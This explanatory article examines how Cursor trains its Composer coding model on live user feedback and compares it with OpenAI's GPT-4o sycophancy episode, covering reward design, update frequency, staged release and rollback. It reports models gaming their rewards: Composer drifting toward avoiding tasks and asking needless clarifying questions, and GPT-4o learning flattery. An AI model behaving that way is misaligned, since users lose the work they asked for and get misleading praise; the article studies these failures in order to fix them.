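Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. On a task where Composer succeeds 40% of the time, trying scores an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A discarded example or a question scores 0, so avoiding the task scores higher, as it does for any task with a success rate below 50%. Tab's reward deliberately gave 0 for showing nothing, because silence is the right response when the user's next step is unclear. But Composer's users had asked for work, so a score of 0 for avoiding a task rewarded Composer for not doing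 what they asked.

Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as negative examples. With a penalty of 1, a broken command becomes worse than an honest attempt in the example. The second problem was subtler because clarifying questions are sometimes useful. But the reward never penalized asking too many, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the share of responses with edits. The post doesn't say how long either problem lasted.

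This kind of failure also occurs without fast updating. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar behavior in the model's main training, which uses simulated coding sessions. The model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor occasionally added rewards to discourage such habits. Its separate tests include questions that the model should answer without changing any code, to check for over-eager editing.

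Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they notice when the work isn't done. If the reward captures what users want, they reason, a higher reward means a better model. The GPT-4o episode shows that this condition can fail, since real users rewarded flattery. Whether users keep an edit in their code is probably a better measure than a thumbs-up, because it reflects what they did with the result, although they can also keep code with a hidden security flaw for months.

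### Update interval and memory length

Neither case provides much evidence about how quickly to discount old feedback. OpenAI's thumbs data was biased, and averaging it over a longer or shorter period wouldn't remove the bias. If clicks overrate flattering answers by 10 percentage points every day, a one-week average and a one-year average will both overrate them by 10 points. OpenAI also wasn't updating GPT-4o after each conversation. Developers normally freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. OpenAI's mistake was to give a new source of feedback too much influence relative to an older and better one.

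The "short-term feedback" that OpenAI blamed is feedback users give soon after an answer. This is a separate issue from how many past judgments a learner still takes into account. Even ten years of thumbs-up clicks might not show whether people were glad of the advice a month later.

Each new version of Composer starts from the weights of the previous one, so it keeps much of what the model learned earlier, even though the latest update uses only recent sessions. How long that learning lasts depends on the size of each update as well as Cursor's five-hour interval between updates. If every update moved Composer's behavior 5% of the way toward what the latest feedback favored, its memory would be about 20 updates, or 100 hours. At 50%, it would be two updates, or ten hours. Cassano says the steps have to be very large, but he doesn't give a figure for calculating the memory.

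The model is updated so often because the training method needs data from the same version of the model that it is about to change. After each update, the earlier sessions come from an older version, and training on them would be harder and could push a behavior past the point where it still helps. People's tastes seem to drift far too slowly to require such frequent updates. The upper limit on drift from the Chatbot Arena votes discussed earlier is less than 0.002 percentage points in five hours. Coding habits may change faster than that, but hardly fast enough to explain the schedule.

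Frequent updates also rely on noisy feedback. In a simulation, a developer can have the model try the same task 16 times. If the model succeeds half the time, this estimates its success rate with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 50 points for the single attempt a live user provides. Cursor therefore needs large batches to make progress. Cassano also says a model must already be good before this kind of training can begin, because otherwise people won't use it and provide feedback.

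The A/B results show that Composer improved, but they don't compare five-hour updates with daily or weekly ones. Cursor doesn't expect to keep shortening the cycle. Users now usually respond within an hour of an edit, but their responses will arrive later as Composer takes on tasks that last several hours, so Cassano expects the time between updates to grow again. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result.

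User corrections may also be clearer feedback than rejections, because a corrected answer shows what the person wanted. *Echo* (2026) proposes a way to learn from these corrections.

### Staged release and rollback

A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by controlling how soon it reaches everyone and how easy it is to withdraw, without changing how fast the model learns. The two companies' published accounts compare as follows.

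| | GPT-4o | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Time between updates | About ten weeks on average for major updates | As little as five hours |
| Time to detect the problem | Three days after the release began | Not published |
| Checks before release | Offline and safety evaluations, expert testing, small A/B test | Automated tests for regressions |
| Reversal | Prompt change on the third night, then a rollback taking about a day | Changes to the reward; no rollback described |

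Detection time matters more when updates are frequent. If Cursor needed three days to notice a problem, as OpenAI did, it could release 14 more versions in the meantime, all built on the faulty one. Rolling back would then mean returning to the last good version and losing any improvements made since. If Cursor has kept every version and can test for the fault, it could find the last good one in about four tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range.

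With a staged release, only a few people receive the update at first. Suppose a developer gives it to 1% of users for three days, and that this is long enough to reveal any serious fault. If the update is bad, the other 99% avoid three days of harm. If it is good, they miss three days of benefit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when

chance the update is bad × daily harm > chance it is good × daily benefit

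If the harm from a bad update is 20 times the benefit of a good one, waiting is better than updating once the chance of a bad update exceeds about 5%.

In April 2025, 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been five million people. Even if only one in 10,000 of them had complained about flattery, OpenAI would have received 500 complaints. But OpenAI had already tested the update on a small group, and the results had encouraged it to go ahead. A staged release helps only if someone looks for evidence that the model's training reward doesn't already measure. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, from Cognition, another maker of coding models, describes a more targeted trial. Cognition gave an unfinished model to a small subset of users while it was already investigating specific faults, including the model's overthinking and excessive checking of its own work.

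Staging is harder to combine with Cursor's method, which learns from the version people are using. A version available to only 1% of users takes a hundred times as long to collect the same number of sessions. Cursor could train on smaller, noisier batches or wait longer between updates.
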